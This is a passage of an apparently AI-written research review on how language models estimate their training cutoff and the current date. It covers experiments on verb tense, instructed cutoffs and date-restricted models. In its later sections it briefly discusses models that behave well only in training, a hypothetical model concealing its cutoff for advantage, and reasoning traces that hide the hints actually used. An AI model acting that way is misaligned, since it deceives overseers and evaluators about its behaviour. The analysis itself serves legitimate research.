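For most of these models, the declarative year was again easier to change than the associative year. But the difference was much smaller than in the 1B model, and it was reversed for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5-2B. Qwen3.5-27B switched tense in exactly the right year for more than half of the targets. So a prompt can change the associative year in some models, but size alone doesn't predict which ones, since the 4B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5 almost never matched the target year.

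Exact matching is a strict test, because a model that fully accepted that it was 2040 might still fail by writing "In 2040 there were" about the months already past and switching to "will" at 2041. Without figures for near misses, it is hard to tell how far off Qwen3.5-27B was on the 47 percent of targets it missed.

All these models have downloadable weights and at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. Those models might do better, given the jump to 53.3 percent in the largest Qwen model, but Gemma 3 27B did worse than two smaller Gemma 3 models.

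### Dates in ordinary prompts

In the unmodified OLMo 2 models, the year given when asked agrees with the year implied by verb tense because the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples both point to about 2023. The two could disagree if a developer fine-tuned an old model on new conversations, or a new model on old ones. A system prompt containing today's date, which many products use, can also separate them. With such a prompt, a model with a 2025 cutoff may correctly answer 2026 when asked for the year but still use the future tense for events in 2026.

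How much this matters depends on what else follows the date in the prompt. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on standard tests, changing only the date in the system prompt to different dates throughout 2024. The questions had nothing to do with the date, yet the gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems. However, the gap between the best and worst of a year's dates will be large even if each date has only a small random effect.

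Accuracy showed no consistent trend over the year, and a given date was no more likely than chance to help or hurt two models at once. The prompted date therefore affects much more than a model's answer about the year, but on these tests the effect looks like noise. Zahran and colleagues found a more meaningful response in Llama models, which often refused ordinary questions when given a date, such as 1963 or 3846, that was far from the cutoff in their prompt. Some refusals included text explicitly questioning the date.

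Neither study tested tasks where the year should matter, such as working out how long a bridge has been standing, and neither did Van Adrichem and colleagues. Nobody has shown whether the associative year is part of why some deployed models respond as if the date they are given might be wrong.

### Word statistics or a belief about the date

The associative year may show only which verbs tend to follow which numbers in the training text. A model could learn that "there were" follows "In 2015" and "there will" follows "In 2030" without representing the present. The counts support this reading, since counting only the exact phrase puts the switch from "were" to "will" within two years of the models' own switch.

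In a further experiment, Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with one of 29 events, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to the 2026 Games. If the models had an idea of the current date and knew when the events would take place, they should have switched tense for events after 2023. All four versions of OLMo 2 tested kept to the past tense, even for events in 2026 and 2028. Models this small may not know the dates, and most sentences that begin with "During" describe something that has already happened. Still, the results give no sign that the models switch tense in sentences without a year.

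The team also asked about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, and worked out the year each answer implied. The pretrained models gave the answer that was current in 2023 for 4 percent of the prompts and an older one for 81 percent. The fine-tuned models gave the 2023 answer for 25 percent but declined to answer 54 percent. A model whose verb tense switches in 2023 can therefore still name an Olympic host from years before. A model's factual answers may also be easier to update than its verb tense, since Zhao and colleagues brought Llama 2's answers closer to 2022 with five up-to-date examples in the prompt.

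A pattern that comes from word statistics may still be more than a list of word pairs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why models represent the months as points on a circle and historical years as points along a smooth curve. They proved that these shapes follow from how often the words for months or years appear near each other, if that frequency depends only on the time between the months or years. Very simple models trained only on these counts produce the same shapes.

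Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months appear together, and the circle remained. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, vary with the time of year, so the remaining text was still enough to put the months in order. Word statistics can therefore give a model a general representation of time that doesn't depend on any particular pair of words. This helps explain why the switch in tense appears with so many different verbs and phrases, but it doesn't show that the model marks one point on the curve as the present.

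*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for when something inside a model is enough like a belief to be called one. It should be accurate, be coherent, work uniformly across subjects, and affect the model's output. The criteria were meant for how a model represents whether a sentence is true, so applying them to a date is a stretch, but they are still a useful check.

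The associative year is fairly accurate, and the swaps inside OLMo 2 7B show that the model uses the underlying representation to choose its verbs. But the associative year does badly on uniformity, because the switch in verb tense disappears when an event replaces the year. It also does badly on coherence, because the team could move it by decades without changing the model's answer to "what year is it?" The past tense itself may not have a single representation, because *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of tense in language models, leaves open whether "he was" and "yesterday" share one.

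On this evidence, the associative year is a good clue to when a model's training text was written but is unlikely to reflect a belief about today's date. The team could test this further with its existing copies of OLMo 2 1B, whose verbs switch tense in 2017 or 2041 but which still answer 2022 or 2023 when asked the year. If those copies also calculated people's ages as if it were 2017 or 2041, word pairs would be a much less convincing explanation.

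## Telling a model to adopt an earlier cutoff

Researchers can tell a model in a prompt that its knowledge ends in, say, 2018, instead of relying on the cutoff it reports, and then check its answers for later information. If the model followed this instruction, its answers would contain only what someone could have known in 2018.

Models told to adopt an earlier cutoff mostly comply when asked directly about a later fact. They do worse when a later event affects the answer but the question doesn't mention it. Their forecasts are also more accurate than they would be if the models really didn't know about later events, even when their written reasoning refers to nothing after the cutoff.

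### Three kinds of question

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* In the prompt, they gave each model a date on which its memory ends and told it to assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. The success rates are averages over the three models and two wordings of the prompt.

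| Question set | Example | Instructed cutoff | Answer that fits the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 direct facts | Has El Salvador adopted Bitcoin as legal tender? | 2021 | No | 82.5% |
| 303 words with new meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? | About 2010 | The sound of a clock | 70.0% |
| 689 counterfactuals | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? | 2018 | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Bitcoin question is easy because it names the fact the model has to leave out. The model only needs to recall when El Salvador adopted Bitcoin, compare that date with the cutoff and give the other answer. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic that moved the Games to 2021, so the model has to recognize that its answer depends on an event after 2018 and then work out what it would have expected without that event.

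The 70 percent success rate for word meanings is less impressive than it looks, because Gao and colleagues counted any shift toward the old meaning, relative to the new one, as a success. Suppose a definition's similarity is 0.30 to the old meaning and 0.80 to the new one, and the prompt changes these to 0.31 and 0.79. The old meaning's share rises from 27.3 to 28.2 percent, which counts as a success even though the model still gives the modern definition. If the prompt only caused random rewording, about half the words would count as successes.

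### Restating the cutoff before answering

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds one or two short steps between the instruction and the answer. In Self-Recall, the model first writes a sentence stating its cutoff. In Question-Recall, it first writes a sentence giving facts relevant to the question and their years, or saying that nothing relevant happened before the cutoff.

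One example tells the model to adopt a cutoff of 2005 and asks when the YouTube Partner Program launched. Given only the basic instruction, the model answered 2007, the actual launch year. With Self-Recall, it first wrote that its knowledge was limited to information up to December 31, 2004, and then chose "Never launched", the expected answer.

The table gives success rates on the counterfactual questions. The team counted only the answer that fits the cutoff as a success, so a model that switched to some other wrong answer failed.

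| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The combined method also raised success on direct facts by 12 percentage points for Llama and 10 for GPT-4o, but lowered it by 2 for gpt-oss-120b. It made little difference to success on word meanings. In one example, a model wrote that its knowledge was limited to before 2003, then gave the modern definition of "flash mob", which mentioned social media.

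Asai and colleagues suggest that Self-Recall works because the model has declared the restriction itself. A simpler explanation is that the reminder comes right before the answer. They could have tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt.

With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4 percent of the counterfactual questions in Gao and colleagues' earlier study, but on 50.5 percent in Asai and colleagues' study. Asai and colleagues used four answer options instead of two and dropped questions that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. Neither change obviously explains such a large difference. Both studies found direct facts easier than indirect questions, but 19.2 percent is an unreliable estimate of how often models succeed on the indirect ones.

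### Moving the cutoff away from the event

Asai and colleagues also built a benchmark of 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the 13th to the 21st. They kept only the events that the model dated correctly when given no cutoff. They then set the cutoff anywhere from the year of the event to nine years before it, and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred, to which the right answer is always "No".

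They report that with the basic instruction, Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 67 percent with a cutoff in the year of the event to 75 percent with a cutoff nine years earlier. With both recall steps, it stayed between 89 and 91 percent regardless of the gap between cutoff and event. The gap therefore matters a little, but much less than the wording of the prompt.

Step-by-step reasoning raised the average here from 72 to 82 percent, although it had hurt Llama and GPT-4o on the counterfactual questions. It probably helped because a model reasoning about a named battle writes down the battle's date, which it can then compare with the cutoff. Reasoning about the YouTube program also brought up the true launch date, but the model just gave that date as its answer.

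The benchmark's reported results include no events from before the cutoff, so a model that answered "No" to everything would score 100 percent. Some of the improvement could come from models becoming more likely to answer "No". The gains on the counterfactual questions are better evidence that the method works, since a model can't get those right by always answering "No".

### Forecasts that stay too accurate

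A model can give the expected answer while plainly using later knowledge. In one of Asai and colleagues' examples, a model told to adopt a 2021 cutoff wrote that El Salvador's legislature had voted on June 9, 2021, to make Bitcoin legal tender. It added that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No", which counts as a success.

Forecasts are a stricter test, because later knowledge can make a model's probability more accurate without appearing in the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 200 forecasting questions that were settled before every model's cutoff and about 275 that were settled after all the cutoffs. They told every model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

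The instruction closed only 48 percent of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91 percent for business questions and 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get far more coverage. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent, with the explanation that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified.

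The later questions were hardly more difficult. Human forecasters had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a difference of 0.011. For the models, the difference was 0.064 to 0.097 even when they were told to adopt an earlier cutoff. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions settled after both models' training data ended.

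Most of this advantage was not visible in the models' explanations. When Li and colleagues asked for written reasoning, over 98 percent of it did not mention anything after the instructed cutoff.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much the visible references affect the forecast. They split each explanation into statements, checked when each one first became public, and reran the model with different subsets to see how far each statement moved the forecast. When the models were given only a date instruction, later facts accounted for 1.0 to 5.2 percent of the reasoning that drove the forecast. On questions whose answers the models couldn't have known, the figure was 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

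When the models reviewed and corrected their own reasoning, the share for the worst model, Qwen3.5-35B, fell from 5.2 to 1.6 percent. Its accuracy score fell only from 80.5 to 79.9, so the removed statements were evidently contributing little. Checking each statement against outside sources was more useful when the models could search the web, where it cut the share from 4.7–13.1 percent to 0.8–1.8 percent. The model that makes the final forecast still has its memory of later events, even after this check.

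A model's claims about its knowledge are easier to change with a prompt than the knowledge itself. When Qian and colleagues told models to answer as of a past date, the rate at which Llama 3.3 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 63 percent to zero, and GPT-4o's rate fell from 33 to 4 percent. Both models' accuracy changed by no more than a point. But DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of such claims rose from 37 to 46 percent.

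### Failing to suppress a fact or to see that it matters

A model that answers "2021" to the Olympics question may be unable to keep the postponement out of its answer, or it may have failed to identify the postponement as later than its instructed cutoff. Gao and colleagues' results for reasoning models suggest that the second problem is common. With the basic instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72 percent of the counterfactual questions, while DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model, succeeded on 15 percent. The two models should contain much the same facts, so R1 probably did better because its reasoning identified which ones to leave out.

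To do that, R1 may have to use the knowledge it was told to ignore. It could recall that a pandemic delayed the Games, place the pandemic after 2018 and then undo its effect. Success of this kind shows that the model can simulate an earlier state of knowledge, but it still has access to the later facts. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that prompting can't guarantee that a model truly forgets.

This may also explain why the three reasoning models did worse in the forecasting test, with a gap of 0.086 against 0.064 for the others. A model can undo the effect of an event it has identified, but a vague sense that an outcome is likely isn't tied to a date. Since nothing in the weights marks when a fact was learned, the model may be unable to distinguish a memory from a good guess. It's also possible that the reasoning models had memorized more of the outcomes.

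The errors on historical events are harder to explain as a failure to see what was relevant. The question names the event and the model can date it, yet with the basic instruction Llama still said in 28 percent of cases that the event had occurred. Most of these errors disappeared when the model restated the cutoff and recalled the relevant facts, so it could usually follow the instruction but hadn't applied it.

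Dates in prompts can change what models predict. Jia took real economic data and relabeled it with a date five and a half years away. When the new date fell in a crisis, such as late 2008, models tended to predict falling markets even though the data came from another period. The effect was clear in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three from 2024 where Jia could measure it. A date therefore brings up what the model knows about that period, including what happened next, which an instructed cutoff is meant to exclude. Other behavior may hardly respond to a date, as van Adrichem and colleagues found for verb tense in OLMo 2.

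One could test the two explanations directly by naming the event in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it has never heard of COVID-19. If it then answered "2020", it had probably failed to make the connection originally. If it still answered "2021", it probably couldn't suppress the fact. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Asai and colleagues tried this.

### Models trained only on earlier text

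A model trained only on text from before a fixed date has no later facts to suppress, provided its documents are dated correctly. Documents are sometimes misdated, which lets later facts in. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, correctly identified who was American president in 1936. Such leaks are rare. In their own test of five historical models, including Talkie, no model showed knowledge of more than 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff.

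How much ability a model loses when its training text is limited by date depends on how much text is left. *DatedGPT*'s 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 100 billion tokens, average between 39.4 and 41.8 percent on seven standard tests. SmolLM-1.7B, a slightly larger model without a strict cutoff, scores 41.1, so a strict cutoff makes little difference at this size. But each cutoff needs its own training run, which took about 2,000 GPU hours for *DatedGPT*, so nobody has made such a series at the scale of a leading model. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reaches 4 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that limiting the text by date limits performance.

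Historical models lose much more. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation for an everyday scene, and guessing would score 25 percent. Luo and colleagues' 1913 model scores 36 percent, Talkie scores 50, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller modern model, scores 66. Part of that difference is due to language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the prose of the 1800s, Talkie scored 52 percent and Qwen 54.

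*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly by asking models to answer as a writer from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930. On 234 questions of knowledge and inference, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 percent and Talkie scored 22.6 percent. For 62 of these questions, the right answer is that the writer couldn't have known, as when the writer of a 1924 radio textbook is asked about an antenna that didn't exist until the 1940s. Even if all of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes were among those 62, it got about 85 percent of them right. However, the instructions told models to reply "insufficient information" in such cases, and the questions name the thing the writer couldn't have known.

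Modern models had more trouble writing convincing passages, where the best score was 71.7. Asked to write as an American army engineer in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones, GPT-4o predicted that both would remain in use "until rifled technology matures further". The answer mentions no later event, but it seems to reflect knowledge of which gun won. Talkie scored only 32.9 on these passages, so its lack of hindsight didn't make up for its weaker writing.

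A model that lacks knowledge of something doesn't always admit it, either. The 2024 version of *DatedGPT* made up an answer when asked about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025. This complicates the scoring of instructed cutoffs, which often treats "no clear definition" or "never launched" as the right answer. A model that had never encountered the term might confidently invent a definition and be marked wrong.

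## Whether the gap is a conflict between beliefs

A model that misreports its cutoff often correctly answers questions about events after the date it gives. This could mean that it has conflicting beliefs about its training. But it may have learned or copied the stated date without holding any belief about it, or it may give a deliberately early date because its knowledge of the last months is patchy. Copying explains the large errors best, but a model can still reason from a copied date.

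### The argument for a conflict

Grok-4 is the clearest example, and the argument goes like this:

1. When asked, Grok-4 gives October 2023 as the end of its training data.
2. That answer expresses a belief.
3. Grok-4 answers questions about most of 2024 accurately and rarely declines them.
4. Those answers presuppose that its training data runs well into 2024.
5. So its stated belief about its training data conflicts with the belief it uses.

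Pęzik and colleagues measured both the stated date and the accuracy, so any doubt must be about inferring beliefs from those measurements. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a state can represent something without being a belief, since a belief is judged correct or incorrect by whether it is true. If Grok-4 outputs "October 2023" only because those words tend to follow the question, the answer may not express any view of its training. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence, but warn that the usual experiments may not measure them correctly.

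The inference from accurate answers to a belief about the training data is even weaker. A model can name the winner of a 2024 election without having a view about when its training ended. Similarly, someone who claims to have stopped following the news in 2023 but knows who won in 2024 is mistaken, but they needn't also hold a correct belief about when they stopped. Grok-4's answers may be inconsistent in the same way.

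If a model held two conflicting beliefs about its cutoff, the conflict would have to appear in behavior that depends on a cutoff, such as declining a question because of its date. A refusal is ambiguous, though, because a model may also decline when it can't recall an answer. Questions about made-up events would help distinguish these cases. Suppose a model replies that it has never heard of an invented prize from 2022, but that an invented prize from 2025 is after its cutoff. Memory can't explain the difference because neither prize exists, so the year at which the reply changes would be the cutoff the model uses.

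### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model uses its stated date | It starts declining questions at that date |
| The date is deliberately cautious | The date falls slightly before the point where the model's knowledge drops |
| The model learned or copied the date | The date follows the prompt or the fine-tuning data |

When a model's stated cutoff is badly wrong, its refusals seldom begin at that date. Grok-4's begin more than a year later, and Claude Sonnet 4's scores don't collapse until December 2024, eight months after its stated cutoff. gpt-oss-120b's stated cutoff is September 2021, but it declines only 5.9 percent of questions about events up to September 2023. Even if all those refusals concerned events after September 2021, it would have declined only about 8 percent of the questions about the two years after that date.

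Some models fit the prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash refuses nearly everything from the month it gives as its cutoff, and GPT-4o does so from the month after. But post-training alone could produce this match, so the match doesn't show that the models use their stated cutoffs when they refuse.

Qian and colleagues conclude that frontier models stop claiming knowledge "at a date they believe" rather than where their knowledge ends. Llama 3.3 supports this, since its claims outlast its knowledge by six or seven quarters, whichever of two thresholds is used to decide where each ends. The other models provide little support. GPT-5's claims and knowledge end in the same quarter, so its results fit either explanation. GPT-4o's claims outlast its knowledge by one quarter or six, depending on the threshold.

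Caution would explain only small gaps. Anthropic's two published dates are at most six months apart, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's knowledge may run up to a few months past its published cutoff. Of the 20 models in LLMLagBench that report a date before their last changepoint, at most three are within six months of it, and ten are more than a year early. Nine other models report a date that is too late, the opposite of what caution would produce.

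Pęzik and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss-120b's early stated cutoff reflects either very conservative fine-tuning or a poor ability to assess itself. But the rest of its behavior isn't conservative, since it attempts about two thirds of the questions about events after its changepoint and gets most of them wrong. The developer might still have chosen an early date out of caution and trained the model to repeat it, in which case the answer would be a learned sentence rather than a sign of the model's own caution.

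The explanation with the most direct support is that models copy the cutoffs they state. GPT-5.4 repeated a date that it attributed to its system prompt, and fine-tuning OLMo 2 on shifted years changed the year it gave by as much as two centuries. GPT-5.5 reportedly also gave June 2024, although the technology magazine Stuff puts the end of its training knowledge at December 1, 2025. Gemma 3 4B and 27B both gave November 9, 2023, nine months before Google's published cutoff. That date probably came from a shared source in their training or prompts, because two models are unlikely to produce the same wrong day independently.

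The chat templates contain dates that a model can copy. All six that Zahran and colleagues examined include a fixed cutoff, such as April 2024 for IBM's Granite and June 2025 for SmolLM3. Llama 3.1's template also gives July 26, 2024, as today's date unless the software running the model supplies another, so a wrong answer about the current date can also be copied from the template.

This explanation can fit almost any self-reported cutoff, because nearly any month appears somewhere in a model's training text. A match found afterward is therefore weak evidence. gpt-oss-120b didn't even report the date in its own template. A proper test would fine-tune copies of one model on conversations that give different cutoffs, then check whether each copy reports the cutoff it was trained on.

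### A cutoff that a model reasons from

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, provide the best evidence that a stated cutoff can affect a model's answers to questions that aren't about cutoffs. In an experiment added in a later revision, they gave a March 2023 version of GPT-4 the first three paragraphs of ten CNN articles, some from 2020 and the others from 2023, and asked whether each excerpt could be part of its pretraining data.

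GPT-4 was right about all ten. Guessing would achieve this about once in a thousand attempts. It cited its September 2021 cutoff and stated that articles from after that date couldn't have been in its data. When the team removed all information about dates, GPT-4 got six right, gave three ambiguous answers and made one mistake. It inferred the timing from the content, noting, for example, that a person in an article had held a different job before September 2021.

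So the model estimated when an article was written, compared that date with its cutoff and drew a conclusion. It couldn't have used the cutoff this way if the cutoff were just a sentence unconnected to the rest of its reasoning. Ngo and colleagues were interested in this because a model that can tell training from deployment could behave well during training but not afterwards.

They acknowledge that the date may have come from a hidden prompt or from fine-tuning. They still count it as the model's knowledge about itself, provided the model uses the date and doesn't merely repeat it. That seems right, since people believe their date of birth because someone told them. A date the model was given can likewise become a belief if the model uses it.

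The experiment is also an easy test because its articles came only from 2020 and 2023. A model that placed its cutoff anywhere from early 2021 to late 2022 would have done just as well. A harder test would include an article about an event from early 2022 that GPT-4 could recall, so that its memory conflicted with its stated cutoff. GPT-4's explanation may also not be the real cause of its answer. Ngo and colleagues cite research in which models followed a pattern in the prompt and then gave a different reason for their answers.

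Newer models also draw conclusions from dates in their prompts. In May 2026, the blogger sphelps asked several models what they could infer about the world after their training (*What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*). Claude Opus 4.7 cited a date of May 9, 2026, and an end-of-January cutoff from its system prompt. It reasoned that it must have been released after its training ended, but acknowledged that the date might be part of a test. These are single transcripts, and sphelps had no direct evidence that the models quoted their prompts accurately.

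### Whether "belief in use" names one thing

A model's stated cutoff can conflict with the cutoff it uses only if it uses a particular one. But Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs differ between sources, and Ai2 adds that a model may treat outdated information on some topics as current. If so, no single stated date could match all of a model's answers.

The current year has the same problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues could change the year OLMo 2 stated without changing the year its verb tense implied. A third method, used by Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) in *The Other Mind*, produces yet another year. They asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 are. People generally distinguish near things more finely than distant ones, so the neighboring years that a model rates as least alike should be close to the year it treats as the present.

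By this measure, the present was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and the smaller pretrained version switches verb tense at 2022. The 2010 estimate does not show that the 70B model believes it is 2010. Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect these estimates, and used 2025 as the reference year for every model in their main analysis.

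Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer a way to test whether a model has a single belief about something. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as diagnosing kidney disease, and asked each model 16 questions about every case. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

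This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. So a capable model's statements often agree with its decisions, which makes the large errors about cutoffs look unusual. One likely reason for the difference is that the prompt contains the patient's record but usually not the evidence about the model's training.

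The same method could work for cutoffs. A tester could ask a model what its cutoff is, whether particular articles could be in its training data, and which questions it would need to look up, then check whether one date predicts all the answers. For Grok-4, that date would have to account for both a stated cutoff of October 2023 and refusals that begin around November 2024.

Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the model's weights or to a single conversation. They found that a model's inferred beliefs change as it reasons. Researchers generally put each test question to a model in a fresh conversation, so when Grok-4 gives October 2023 as its cutoff in one and describes a 2024 event in another, neither conversation contains both answers. A model that gave both answers in the same conversation, and kept to its stated date when someone pointed out the contradiction, would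 be a better example of conflicting beliefs.

### Introspection or inference

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mind that isn't available to anyone else. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behavior. A model with this kind of access to its training could report its cutoff without a prompt or any deduction.

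A correct answer wouldn't be enough to show this. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of technical questions about itself, but general knowledge of language models would be enough to answer many of them, such as whether it was built from computer code.

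*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which a model must describe itself better than another model could from the same outside information. The paper applies this test to sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Earlier work had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, the comparison with another model indicated that the first model relied on surface cues in the text, which any reader could use.

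Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on records of that behavior. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) says differences between the two models could explain the result. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers also need evidence about the internal mechanism.

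There is some evidence that a model's weights can retain traces of the order of its training, which could bear on cutoffs. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in sequence. They replaced the names of real people with invented ones so that the model couldn't rely on earlier knowledge. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for names left out of the classifier's training.

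The model could also learn to report which stage a name came from. After further fine-tuning on questions about this, it answered correctly about 80 percent of the time for names not covered in that fine-tuning. The trace weakened but remained when the team trained the model for another 30 passes on all six sets mixed together.

This still wouldn't give a model its cutoff. The trace depends on how recently and how much the model trained on a fact, not on when the event happened. If a developer shuffles articles from 2021 and 2023 together in pretraining, the order in which the model sees them is unrelated to their dates. In a control where Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six sets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The trace might be more useful if a developer adds newer text in a separate late stage, but the model would still have to connect learning something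 late in training with a calendar date.

More practically, a model could infer its cutoff from the latest events it can describe, adding a few months because there is little text about the end of its training period. To estimate the current date, it would also have to add the delay between cutoff and release and the time since release. The delay was four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for the gpt-oss models. For example, if the latest events a model can describe clearly are from October 2024, adding three months gives an estimated cutoff of January 2025. Adding eight months for the delay and six months of use gives an estimated current date of March 2026.

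Controlled tests of whether models can do this seem to be lacking. DeepSeek's R1 named the right month, but that is only one answer. A controlled test would need a prompt that contains no date, which is hard to arrange. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues called a model through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, with an empty system prompt and no internet access. The model still gave the correct date, evidently because the provider had inserted it into the prompt.

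### Error and dishonesty

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Smolin and Wilder similarly argue that evaluators have to define deception relative to a model's beliefs. Calling Grok-4's answer dishonest would require evidence that the model has a more accurate belief about its cutoff and is hiding it. Its knowledge of events in 2024 isn't that evidence, because a model can know about those events without inferring what they imply about its training.

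If a model copied its stated cutoff, it may have no conflicting belief to hide. GPT-5.4 openly told a user that its cutoff came from its system prompt. If that date was out of date, the mistake was OpenAI's. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date, it almost stopped claiming to know financial outcomes. Those denials could badly mislead someone testing its forecasts, but the model was following the prompt.

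A model that was concealing its cutoff might give an accurate date in most settings but an earlier one where the truth would put it at a disadvantage, for example by disqualifying it from a forecasting test. None of the cutoff experiments described here varied the model's incentives in this way. A model's written reasoning might reveal a hidden motive, but the model could also have one that doesn't appear there. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes tests in which models used planted hints to reach an answer but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces.

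Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that if an internal representation met their criteria for belief, researchers could use it to check a model's honesty even on questions where they don't know the truth. The developer can often supply the true cutoff, but comparing it with the model's answer can show only that the answer is wrong, not whether the model had better information.
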